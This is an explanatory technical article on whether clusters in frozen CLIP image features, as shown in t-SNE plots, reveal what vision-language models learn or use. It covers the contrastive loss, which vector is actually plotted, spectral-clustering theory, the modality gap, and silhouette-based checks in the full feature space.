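# Whether clusters in frozen CLIP features show what a vision-language model uses

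## What CLIP computes and what a cluster plot is taken to show

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training neural networks to match images with text. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in January 2021. Many systems that answer questions about pictures now contain a CLIP image encoder or a close relative of one. The encoder turns a picture into vectors, or lists of numbers. Once the network's weights are fixed after training, researchers call these vectors frozen features.

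Researchers often plot frozen features by running a set of photographs through the encoder, using an algorithm to reduce each long vector to a point in two dimensions, and colouring each point by the object in the photograph. With CLIP, points of the same colour tend to cluster, with dogs in one place and trucks in another. People offer such plots as evidence that the model has learned what a dog is, or that it uses what it has learned when it answers. These are different claims, and how well a plot supports either depends on where in the computation the plotted vectors come from.

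### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, built largely from the words and article titles of English Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. They used only the text as supervision, without sorting the images into a fixed set of classes.

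CLIP trains two networks together: an image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer), which produces one vector for the picture, and a text encoder (a transformer), which produces one for the caption. A learned matrix for each encoder maps its vector into a shared space, and the model then scales both vectors to length 1. The dot product of two scaled vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions.

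CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict captions word for word. It learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Exact wording is hard to predict because people describe the same picture in many ways. Training the network only to match pictures with their captions made learning another four times more efficient, and this became CLIP's training task.

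It works on a batch of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the unit vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for that of text $j$. The model computes all $N^2$ scores

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\tau}$$

of which $N$ belong to true pairs and $N^2 - N$ to false ones. The contrastive loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

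The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $i$ out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption $i$. The loss depends only on relative scores, so a true pair with a modest cosine similarity adds little to it as long as the false pairs score clearly lower.

The temperature $\tau$, which the model learns during training, controls how strongly differences in cosine similarity affect the probability assigned to each caption. Radford and colleagues started $\tau$ at 0.07 and capped the multiplier $1/\tau$ at 100. If one caption's cosine similarity with an image exceeds another's by 0.05, the closer caption gets about twice the probability of the other at the starting temperature. At the cap it gets about 148 times as much, since the scores then differ by 5 and $e^5 \approx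 148$. Differences in angle too small to notice in a two-dimensional plot can therefore decide a match. Each training batch had $N = 32{,}768$ image-caption pairs, so the correct caption for each image competed against 32,767 wrong ones at every step.

Later models in the same style vary the training method. SigLIP, for example, scores each image-text pair separately with a sigmoid function instead of comparing pairs across the whole batch, according to Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation.

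### The zero-shot classifier

CLIP has no built-in list of classes. To sort images into, say, ten kinds, a user writes one sentence per kind, such as "A photo of a dog.", and passes each through the text encoder to get vectors $v_1, \dots, v_{10}$. For an image with vector $u$ the probability of class $k$ is

$$p(k \mid u) = \frac{e^{u \cdot v_k/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{u \cdot v_m/\tau}}$$

and the prediction is the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity with the image. (The temperature changes how confident the probabilities look, never which class wins.) This is the zero-shot classifier, so named because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% on ImageNet this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known network that had learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training images.

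Radford and colleagues point out that the formula is a linear classifier whose weights are the text vectors, so the text encoder in effect produces a new classifier for each list of class names. Putting the bare class name into "A photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5, with no change to the image vectors. A plot of image features alone leaves out the text vectors, which also help determine CLIP's answer, so its clusters can stay the same while accuracy changes.

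### Patch tokens, pooled output, projected embedding

"CLIP features" can mean several things. ViT-L/14, the large vision transformer in the original CLIP release, cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and represents each patch by a vector of 1,024 numbers. It adds one more vector, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. All 257 vectors then pass through 24 layers, each of which mixes information among them.

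The patches' vectors are called patch tokens. To get the pooled output, CLIP takes the class token after the last layer and rescales its numbers with layer normalisation, as a contributor to the forum thread *Last hidden state vs pooler output in CLIPVisionModel* describes. CLIP then multiplies the pooled output by its learned matrix to get the projected embedding, a vector of 768 numbers that the matching step compares with text.

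| Vector | Size in ViT-L/14 | What usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Patch tokens | 256 vectors of 1,024 numbers | The language model in a generative vision-language model, through a connector |
| Pooled output | One vector of 1,024 numbers | CLIP's final projection; classifiers that researchers train on the features |
| Projected embedding | One vector of 768 numbers | CLIP's matching step, including the zero-shot classifier |

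A generative vision-language model answers in text. It joins a vision encoder to a language model, normally without CLIP's text encoder or final projection. The LLaVA models, for example, use a CLIP ViT-L/14, according to Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*. The language model usually receives the patch tokens after a small trained network, the connector, has converted them to a form it can use. Some designs also condense the tokens. BLIP-2 passes on a set number of "query tokens" per image, and the user's text is padded with one placeholder for each, according to Hugging Face's *BLIP-2* documentation. In both designs, the language model does not receive the single vector that most cluster plots show.

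The step from pooled output to projected embedding looks like a formality, but it discards information. Write $h$ for the pooled output and $W$ for the matrix, so that the projected embedding is $z = Wh$ before scaling. $W$ turns 1,024 numbers into 768, and so there are at least 256 independent directions $n$ with $Wn = 0$. Move $h$ along any of them and

$$W(h + n) = Wh$$

which means that the image's score with every possible sentence stays as it was. Two groups of images could lie far apart in the pooled output and land on top of each other after the projection. The opposite cannot happen, since images with the same pooled output have the same embedding. Likewise, any linear classifier on $z$ has an exact counterpart on $h$, because $a^\top(Wh) = (W^\top a)^\top h$, while a classifier on $h$ may depend on directions that $W$ deletes. The projection also stretches some of the surviving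 directions and shrinks others. Even where nothing disappears, distances between clusters change.

### The CIFAR-10 plot

Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) made a typical plot of this kind in *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*. They wanted to know why vision-language models are bad at binding, which means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object. For example, a model shown a red square and a green circle may respond to "a green square". They suspected the features of CLIP's vision encoder. As a first look, they ran a subset of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes of animals and vehicles, through CLIP ViT-L/14. They then reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours close, which distorts larger distances. The paper doesn't report the number of images or the t-SNE settings.

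Most classes formed clusters that the authors judge clearly separable, although CLIP had never trained on CIFAR-10's labels. Dog, cat, horse and deer overlapped somewhat. The authors conclude from the clusters that the frozen encoder "retains discriminative features". They read the overlap as a sign of superposition, cautiously at first ("hinting at potential superposition"), then more firmly a few lines later, where they say the plot "strongly hints" at it.

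In interpretability research, superposition usually means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It cannot give every feature its own axis, so it gives them directions that overlap slightly, and a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Overlapping clusters are poor evidence for this, because they can occur without superposition. For example, a network without superposition might have three neurons, one each for fur, four legs and hooves. Dogs and cats would both get the vector (1, 1, 0), horses would be close by at (1, 1, 1), and trucks would be further away at (0, 0, 0). This matches the pattern in the plot, and it arises because dogs resemble cats. Some of the overlap may also come from CIFAR-10's images, which are only 32 by 32 pixels, so some cats are hard to tell from dogs. A network with a lot of superposition could also still keep ten classes well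 apart. The paper also uses the word more loosely, for concepts "entangled within shared representational subspaces". Neighbouring clusters nearly fit that meaning by definition, but then the finding shows little more than that similar animals have similar features.

It is also somewhat unclear which vectors the plot shows. The paper refers to "pooler outputs", and `pooler_output` is the name of the pooled output in the Hugging Face software library, which many researchers use to run CLIP. But the paper also describes the vision encoder's output as an embedding of length 768, which for ViT-L/14 is the length of the projected embedding. The pooled output has 1,024 numbers, according to both the model sizes that Radford and colleagues list and a settings file for this encoder on Hugging Face. The paper's count of 1,024 neurons at the output of each of the encoder's 24 blocks is also consistent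 with the larger figure.

The two lengths are easy to confuse. In the smaller ViT-B/32, the pooled output has 768 numbers and the projected embedding has 512. A user started the forum thread *How to get an embedding of size 512 using CLIP* after repeatedly getting the 768-number output instead of the 512-number embedding. Aravindan and colleagues probably did plot pooled outputs, as they say, and took the 768 from a description of CLIP as a whole. Anyone who reruns the analysis can check this by printing the shape of the array before running t-SNE.

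The length of the plotted vectors matters because it shows which space the clusters are in. If the vectors had 768 numbers, the clusters are in the space where CLIP compares images with text. If they had 1,024, the clusters are one step earlier, and part of what separates them may lie in directions that the projection removes. For CIFAR-10's ten classes, the difference is probably small. Radford and colleagues got 98.0% on CIFAR-10 with ViT-L/14 when they trained linear classifiers on the vector before the projection, and 96.2% with the zero-shot classifier, which uses the vector after it. Most of the information about class evidently survives the projection. The same may not be true of subtler information, such as which of two objects is red, and the paper was about information of that kind.

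### Grouped, readable, used

A cluster plot may have to support any of three claims about a concept such as "dog":

- The concept is present as a grouping. The evidence for this is a measurement in the full feature space showing that images of dogs lie closer to one another than to other images.
- The concept is readable. This takes a classifier that learns from the features of some images and then predicts the concept correctly on images that it has not seen.
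- The concept is used. To show this, someone has to change the information about the concept, hold the rest fixed, and find that the model's output changes.

None of these implies the one before or after it. A linear classifier can read a concept from features that form no groups. If the features form one even cloud in which brightness increases from left to right, a straight line down the middle separates dark images from bright ones, even though the cloud has no gap. Features can also form clear groups without making a concept readable by a linear classifier. If four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square and each pair of opposite corners shares a label, no straight line separates the two labels.

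Information that can be read from a model's features can have little effect on its answers. Zhang blurred the part of an image that a question was about and looked at 83 cases in which this barely changed the output of one generative model, Qwen3-VL. For each of six models, a linear classifier on the features of the model's own vision encoder could tell blurred images from clean ones with 72% to 79% accuracy. The models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. These rates are not typical, because Zhang chose cases in which the blur had little effect on Qwen3-VL's output. A blur can also be detectable without removing anything that the answer needs.

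Evidence of what a model uses has to come from such an intervention. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, for example, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) extract "concept vectors", directions inside a model that stand for particular concepts. They test these by steering, which means pushing the model's internal activity along a direction and observing whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

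Aravindan and colleagues make all three kinds of claim. Their claim that the clusters are separable is about grouping. Their claim that the encoder "retains discriminative features" is about what can be read from the features, and for CIFAR-10 classes the 98.0% accuracy reported by Radford and colleagues supports it far better than any plot could. The paper's main thesis, that superposition "directly hinders" the model's handling of objects and attributes, is about what the model does with its features, and the cluster plot does not support it. A later experiment with coloured shapes does not fully establish the thesis either, since it found what the paper calls a weak correlation. The paper leaves a more direct causal link to future work.

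## Why contrastive training groups images by class

CLIP's training data has no class labels, and its loss never compares one image with another. Images with similar captions still end up close together, because the captions pull them in similar directions. Take the half of the loss in which image $i$ has to find its caption, and let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that the model gives to caption $j$. Training changes the encoder's weights so that the image's vector $u_i$ moves, as far as it can, in the direction

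$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big(v_i - \sum_j p_{ij}\, v_j\Big)$$

The contrastive loss pushes each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from an average of all the caption vectors, weighted by the probability the model gives each caption of matching the image. The half of the loss that matches captions to images adds a similar term. If one photograph has the caption "a dog asleep on a sofa" and another has "our dog on the couch", the two text vectors are probably close, so training pushes the two image vectors towards nearly the same place.

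Pushing mismatched images and captions apart matters as well as pulling matched ones together. If the loss only rewarded matches, a model could score perfectly by putting every image and caption at the same point. *On the Importance of Contrastive Loss in Multimodal Learning* (2023) proves, for a mathematical model of two encoders, that training on matched pairs alone can align the encoders, but adding mismatched pairs gives much more balanced features, which recover all the main directions in the data.

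Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, describe a shared caption as a hidden link between images. Image-only methods such as SimCLR also use a contrastive loss, but they make each true pair by cropping or recolouring a single photograph, so they never link two different dogs as a shared caption can. Zhang and colleagues tested the value of such links by using CLIP to guide SimCLR's choice of pairs, which improved performance on ImageNet by up to 6.2%.

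### Spectral clustering on a graph of pairs

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph*, turned this idea into a theorem. Draw every image and every caption as a node, and link each image to its caption. Spectral clustering is a standard way to find groups in such a graph. It gives each node $i$ a position $x_i$ that keeps the sum

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

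small, where $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$. A further condition stops all the nodes from landing on one point. In the textbook version, which *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) sets out, the best coordinates are eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, starting from those with the smallest eigenvalues. (The Laplacian has each node's total link strength on its diagonal and minus the link strengths elsewhere.)

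Tan and colleagues proved that minimising SimCLR's loss is equivalent to this problem. The part of the loss that pushes items apart serves as the further condition. For CLIP, they proved an equivalence to what they call generalized spectral clustering, because a link can have a different weight in each direction. If ten photographs share the caption "dog", each photograph's link to the caption has weight 1, while the caption's link back to each photograph has weight 1/10.

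A graph of four images and two captions shows how classes emerge. Photographs A and B have the caption "a dog", C and D have "a truck", and for simplicity all links have weight 1. The sum is then

$$\lVert x_A - x_{dog}\rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - x_{dog}\rVert^2 + \lVert x_C - x_{truck}\rVert^2 + \lVert x_D - x_{truck}\rVert^2$$

Suppose images A and B are each paired with the caption "dog", and images C and D with the caption "truck". CLIP's loss pulls each image toward its own caption and pushes it away from the other one. The pull is zero when A and B have the same vector as the "dog" caption and C and D have the same vector as the "truck" caption. With vectors of length 1, the loss is lowest when the two groups also lie at opposite ends of the sphere. A and B then have the same vector, even though they were never paired with each other and nobody gave either one a class label.

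Now suppose that B shows a dog in the back of a truck, and that it turns up a second time in the data with the caption "a truck". The extra link joins the two halves of the graph. These are the positions along the first useful eigenvector, with A set to 1:

| Node | Without the extra link | With the extra link |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00 |
| "a dog" | 1 | 0.68 |
| B | 1 | 0.13 |
| "a truck" | -1 | -0.46 |
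| C and D | -1 | -0.68 |

B now lies between the groups. Captions that bridge two classes are one ordinary reason for clusters to overlap.

The theorem describes an idealised CLIP that has a finite number of items and compares all of them at once, whereas CLIP compares only the pairs within a batch. It also assumes that training draws images and captions uniformly, but CLIP's training draws pairs, so common captions come up more often. Tan and colleagues expect this difference in sampling to be negligible with high-quality data.

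A bigger problem is that real captions seldom repeat word for word. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the graph may contain a huge number of isolated links, each joining one image to one caption. If A, B, C and D all have different captions, the graph consists of four separate pairs, and nothing in it connects the two dog images. The loss is then lowest when the pairs sit at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, where the dog images are as far from each other as they are from the truck images.

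So the grouping has to come partly from the encoders, which Tan and colleagues credit with "good prior knowledge" about the data. The text encoder can't set each sentence's vector independently, because it processes "my dog at the beach" and "a dog catching a ball" with the same weights, and the shared word tends to make the outputs similar. The image encoder likewise tends to give similar vectors to photographs that look alike. The spectral account explains how links turn into clusters, but for most of CLIP's data the links between different captions depend on how the networks generalise.

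### Whether image-to-image distances are arbitrary

Contrastive training groups images only indirectly, through their captions, so some researchers doubt that distances between images mean much. If they are right, the clusters in a plot of image features could be partly accidental.

Udandarao, Albanie and Gupta (2022) point out in *SuS-X* that two images at the same distance from a caption may be close together or on opposite sides of it. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the caption, for example, their similarity with each other can be anything from 1 down to -0.82. Udandarao and colleagues expected the other captions to impose "loose constraints" on the distances between images, but still expected these distances to be less well calibrated than image-to-text distances.

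The gradient of the loss also supports this doubt. In *IsoCLIP*, Magistri, Goswami and colleagues (2026) derived how the loss acts on the pooled output $h$, before the projection matrix $W$. The pull from the caption passes through $W^\top W_t$, where $W_t$ is the text encoder's matrix. The other term contains $W^\top W$ but involves only the image itself. It accounts for the scaling to length 1 and does not attract one image to another. Yet $W^\top W$ determines how similar two images are, since their dot product after projection is $h^\top W^\top W h'$. Magistri and colleagues also found that image-to-image comparisons improved when they discarded the directions that $W^\top W_t$ stretches or shrinks most.

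Contrastive training does not directly pull images toward each other, but it can still determine the distances between them. In the graph of dogs and trucks, A and B were not linked and still ended up on the same point.

Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, object that the geometric argument considers only one caption. Say that the shared space has $d$ dimensions, and stack $d$ text vectors as the rows of a square matrix $T$. An image with vector $u$ has the scores $s = Tu$ with these texts, so

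$$u = T^{-1}s$$

The $d$ scores fix the image's vector. Doing this for every image fixes every distance between images, with nothing left over to be arbitrary.

This works only if $T$ has an inverse, which requires the text vectors to be linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Herzog and Wang wrongly state that it is enough for the vectors to be distinct and have length 1. In three dimensions, the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0) meet both of those conditions but lie in one plane. The images (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, -0.8) have identical scores with all three texts (0.6, 0 and 0.36), although their similarity with each other is -0.28. For CLIP, $d$ linearly independent captions probably exist, since hundreds of millions of captions are unlikely to all lie in fewer than $d$ dimensions. But captions about similar things have nearly dependent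 vectors, and then a small error in the scores becomes a large error in $u$.

The text vectors also move during training, so they aren't fixed anchors. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(Mu)\cdot(M^{-\top}v) = u\cdot v$$

and so one could stretch all the image vectors and compensate in the text vectors without changing a single score. Zhang and colleagues found this freedom when they analysed a related loss without the scaling to length 1. The best features were determined only up to a rotation, which preserves distances, and a rescaling of the axes, which does not.

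Herzog and Wang grant that fixed anchors do not exist, and in an appendix they use the scaling to length 1 to remove the freedom. They start with nothing but the table of scores between $N$ images and $N$ texts. A singular value decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, yields a vector $r_i$ for each image such that $u_i = C^\top r_i$, where $C$ is an unknown $d \times d$ matrix. All similarities between images depend only on $Q = CC^\top$, which has $d(d+1)/2$ unknown entries. Each image supplies one linear equation, because its vector has length 1:

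$$r_i^\top Q\, r_i = 1$$

With $d = 768$ there are 295,296 unknowns, and CLIP's training set would supply 400 million equations. Because $N$ is much larger than $d$, Herzog and Wang conclude that at most one solution exists.

This is the same kind of mistake as before, because the equations must also be independent. Suppose that $d = 2$ and that a million images occupy only two points. $Q$ has three unknowns, but the images give only two different equations, so the angle between the points is undetermined. The appendix's argument is therefore weakest when clusters are very tight. If the captions sit at the same two points, their unit lengths determine the angle, but the appendix does not use those lengths. Real images vary far more than this, so the system probably has a single solution.

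Even so, the reply shows only that the image-to-text scores, once fixed, determine the image-to-image distances. Training may not fix the scores, because the loss depends only on differences between them. Even fully determined distances may reflect the background or the lighting rather than the object class.

Many pairs of images from the same class are less similar than pairs from different classes, and this overlap is often cited as evidence that the lack of an image-to-image training objective does harm. On ImageNet, Herzog and Wang found nearly the same overlap in SigLIP, which learns only from image-text pairs, as in SigLIP2, which also has an image-to-image objective. The overlap is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis. Their retrieval and few-shot classification experiments also count against it, though they say the experiments do not strictly disprove it. *One Geometry, Different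 Outcomes* (September 2026) still listed such interpretations of distances within one modality as "contested".

### The modality gap

The most conspicuous grouping in CLIP's shared space has nothing to do with object classes. Image embeddings lie in one region and text embeddings in another, a separation known as the modality gap. A common measure, which *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) uses, is the distance between the two averages:

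$$\Delta = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \right\rVert$$

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) points out that a gap of zero would not show that the embeddings are aligned, because the averages can coincide even when the individual pairs do not.

The spectral account does not predict the gap. In the best arrangement of the small graph, each photograph sat exactly on its caption. But the loss can be indifferent to a gap, as a short construction shows. Take embeddings without one, choose a number $g$ between 0 and 1, and add a coordinate that is positive for images and negative for texts:

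$$u' = \left(\sqrt{1-g^2}\;u,\; g\right), \qquad v' = \left(\sqrt{1-g^2}\;v,\; -g\right)$$

The new vectors still have length 1, and their similarities are

$$u'_i\cdot v'_j = (1-g^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j - g^2, \qquad u'_i\cdot u'_k = (1-g^2)\,u_i\cdot u_k + g^2$$

Subtracting $g^2$ from every image-to-text similarity does not change the probabilities in the loss. Multiplying the temperature by $1-g^2$ cancels the shrinkage, as long as the temperature stays at or above CLIP's floor of 0.01. The loss is then unchanged, but the similarities between different images have all increased. Their order is the same, so each image keeps the same nearest neighbour.

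With $g = 0.5$, the similarity between a photograph of a dog and its caption falls from 0.6 to 0.2, while the photograph's similarity with an unrelated photograph of a truck rises from 0 to 0.25. The dog photograph is now closer to the truck photograph than to its own caption. A plot of images and texts together would show two clear clusters, yet the zero-shot classifier would give the same answers as before. The construction also accounts for Udandarao and colleagues' report that similarities in CLIP are higher on average within a modality than between modalities.

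*Mind the Gap* (2022) traces the gap between CLIP's image and text features to the start of training. An untrained network maps its inputs into a narrow cone, whose position depends on the random starting weights. A model initialised 25 times and given the same data each time produced 25 distinct cones. The features from CLIP's two encoders therefore start out in different cones.

Later experiments show that the starting weights can't be the whole cause of the gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained at the end of training even without the differences in initialisation and data. In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen gave two encoders identical starting weights and trained them on pairs of altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the value CLIP reaches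 in training, the encoders' outputs overlapped at first but separated as soon as training began.

Mager and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss in which every false pair combines outputs from both encoders. They reduced the gap by drawing some false pairs from within the same encoder's outputs. This fits the formulas above, since a gap then raises the similarity of some false pairs and lowers that of the true ones, which increases the loss.

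According to the review in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), other researchers attribute the modality gap to wrongly matched pairs, insufficient training, or a mismatch between what images and captions contain. Several of these causes may well contribute together. The size of the gap is a poor guide to how well a model classifies. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, the gap mostly shrinks as either encoder grows, but zero-shot performance does not show the same steady trend.

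### Several groupings at once

Captions may mention the medium ("a watercolour"), the style or the scene as well as the object, so if shared descriptions bring images together, images should group by all of these. Suppose we have a photograph and a watercolour of a dog, and a photograph and a watercolour of a truck. No two of their captions are identical, so we assume that the encoders link the images, with strength $a$ between images of the same object and $b$ between images in the same medium.

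Putting the dogs at 1 and the trucks at -1 stretches only the two links between images in the same medium. Each has a squared length of 4, so the spectral sum is $8b$. Putting the photographs at 1 and the watercolours at -1 gives $8a$. If captions link images of the same object more strongly than images in the same medium, $a$ is larger than $b$, and the split by object has the lower sum. The split by medium becomes the next direction at right angles to the first, so the same four images form dog and truck clusters along one axis and photograph and watercolour clusters along another.

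Herzog and Wang similarly attribute the wide spread of images within a class to style and other content that the embeddings capture but the class labels leave out. When they kept only the main directions along which class names vary, retrieving driving scenes by weather or time of day became slightly harder.

A plot coloured by object class would hide groups that cut across classes, but colouring the same points by medium or scene might reveal them. Captions rarely mention details such as the number of windows in a building, so they create few links between images that share those details. Any grouping by such details would have to come mainly from how the image encoder treats similar-looking pictures.

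## Checking that the clusters exist in the full feature space

Most plots of CLIP features come from t-SNE, which preserves which images are neighbours much better than it preserves the distances between them. Ten well-separated clusters in a plot can come from features that are also well separated, or from features in which each image is only one or two per cent closer to its own group than to the others. Telling these cases apart requires measuring distances between the original vectors.

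### How t-SNE places the points

Write $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the feature vectors of images $i$ and $j$. For each image, t-SNE turns its distances to all the others into probabilities, called input affinities:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Affinity is high between close neighbours and almost zero between distant images. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how quickly it falls with distance. t-SNE fits this width separately for each image so that the entropy of that image's affinities equals $\log_2 \rho$, where $\rho$ is a setting called the perplexity. At a perplexity of 30, each image's affinities are spread about as widely as if it had 30 equally close neighbours. Widths are smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones, so the plot largely loses differences in density.

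The algorithm then averages the two directions, $P_{ij} = (P_{j|i} + P_{i|j})/2n$ for $n$ images, and gives each image a point $y_i$ in the plane. The points have affinities of their own:

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\neq l}(1+\lVert y_k-y_l\rVert^2)^{-1}}$$

t-SNE moves the points to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

$$\sum_{i\neq j} P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

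This formula penalizes separating points that are close in the feature space much more than it penalizes placing distant points together. The output affinity also falls slowly with distance. It drops to a hundredth of its maximum when two points are about 10 units apart, compared with about 3 units for a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. This slow decline helps create the white space between groups. The points settle in a local minimum, so two runs on the same features can give different layouts.

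### One plot, many datasets

A common measure of how strongly data cluster is the silhouette score. For image $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

and the score of the dataset is the average over all images. It runs from -1 to 1, and a score near 0 means that the clusters barely differ from their surroundings.

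*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) shows that a t-SNE plot cannot reveal the silhouette score of the original data. For any dataset with a positive score under some grouping, the paper proves that there is another dataset with any chosen fraction of that score, however small, and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with any score between 0 and 1.

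The proof rests on one cancellation. Add a constant $C$ to every squared distance, and the input affinities become

$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-(d_{ik}^2+C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\,e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\sum_{k\neq i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = P_{j|i}$$

The affinities don't change, so neither does anything that t-SNE computes from them.

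If all images in the same group are 1 apart and all images in different groups are 2 apart, the silhouette score is $(2-1)/2 = 0.5$. Adding 99 to every squared distance changes the distance within groups to $\sqrt{1+99} = 10$ and the distance between groups to $\sqrt{4+99} \approx 10.15$. The score drops to $0.15/10.15 \approx 0.015$, but the plot stays the same.

Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor for a real dataset of gene activity in 2,638 cells. The t-SNE plots of the two datasets were nearly indistinguishable, although the impostor's clusters were far weaker. UMAP, the other popular method for such plots, also produced qualitatively similar plots of the two.

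The impostor still keeps the order of the distances, so each point has the same nearest neighbour as before, the same second-nearest, and so on. The plot therefore correctly shows which points are closest to each other, but not by how much. Even a small margin may matter in CLIP, because its temperature turns slight differences in cosine similarity into large differences in probability.

An exact impostor also needs many dimensions, because adding a positive constant to every squared distance among $n$ distinct points produces a set that spans $n-1$ dimensions. For 10,000 images that is 9,999 dimensions, but the projected embeddings of ViT-L/14 have only 768. Noise can produce a close approximation in fewer dimensions, because independent noise in hundreds of directions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. In 768 dimensions, noise that adds 9 on average adds between 8 and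 10 for most pairs in the example above. The score then falls from 0.5 to about 0.12, while the gap of 3 between the squared distances remains easy to detect. When Bergam and colleagues sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more uniform as the dimension rose, but the plots looked much the same. Such plots can help someone find groups in noisy data, but they are a poor measure of how strong those groups are.

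### Clusters that vanish from the plot

t-SNE can also hide clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two bell-shaped clouds in 2,000 dimensions, which t-SNE plotted as two clear groups. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the groups disappeared. In so many dimensions, two points from the same cloud are about 1.4 times as far from each other as either is from the cloud's centre. The added point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the dataset, and it drew affinity away from the real groups. Principal component analysis, which plots the directions of greatest variation, barely reacted to the extra point.

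At a perplexity of 1, where each point gives all its affinity to its nearest neighbour, one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of 0.42 indistinguishable in a t-SNE plot from one with a score of 0. On text embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles, 220 added points could halve the silhouette score of the plot. These points were designed to disrupt the plot, and there is no evidence that a set of ordinary photographs would contain many like them.

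Bergam and colleagues report that Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018) proved that t-SNE plots show well-separated clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated, roughly round clusters. These theorems don't show that clusters in a plot imply clusters in the data, which is what a reader of the plot needs to know. They also require more separation than some real datasets have. Yang and colleagues (2021) collected well-clustered real datasets that don't meet the theorems' conditions and that t-SNE plots badly even after reasonable tuning.

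When expected clusters are missing, the cause may be the features, the perplexity or the final layout. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) separate these causes in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* by examining the input affinities before t-SNE computes a layout. An image's precision is the share of its affinity that goes to images with the same label. Its recall is essentially the fraction of same-label images to which it has any connection. If precision is low at every sensible perplexity, no layout can recover the classes. If both measures are high and the plot still doesn't separate the classes, the layout is at fault. Both measures are needed because a very small neighbourhood tends to give high precision while leaving most of a class unconnected.

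### Measuring the groups directly

The full-space check starts with choosing between the pooled output and the projected embedding, since their distances differ. Each vector is then scaled to length 1, which makes squared distance equal to 2 minus twice the cosine similarity, so distance and cosine similarity rank pairs identically.

Next, run k-means, which divides the vectors into $k$ clusters so as to minimise

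$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert u_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster of image $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is that cluster's average vector. The algorithm alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest average and recomputing the averages. It can get stuck, so one runs it from several random starts and keeps the best result.

K-means always returns $k$ clusters, whether or not the data have any. The silhouette score helps, but a positive score doesn't prove that the clusters are separate. If points are spread evenly along a line and k-means cuts the line in half, the score is about 0.63 even though there is no gap between the halves. That is higher than the 0.5 of the two genuine groups above. The score therefore needs a baseline, and one option is to draw random vectors from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same average and covariance as the features, scale them to length 1 and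 repeat the whole procedure. If the real features score no higher, k-means may only be dividing up a single stretched cloud.

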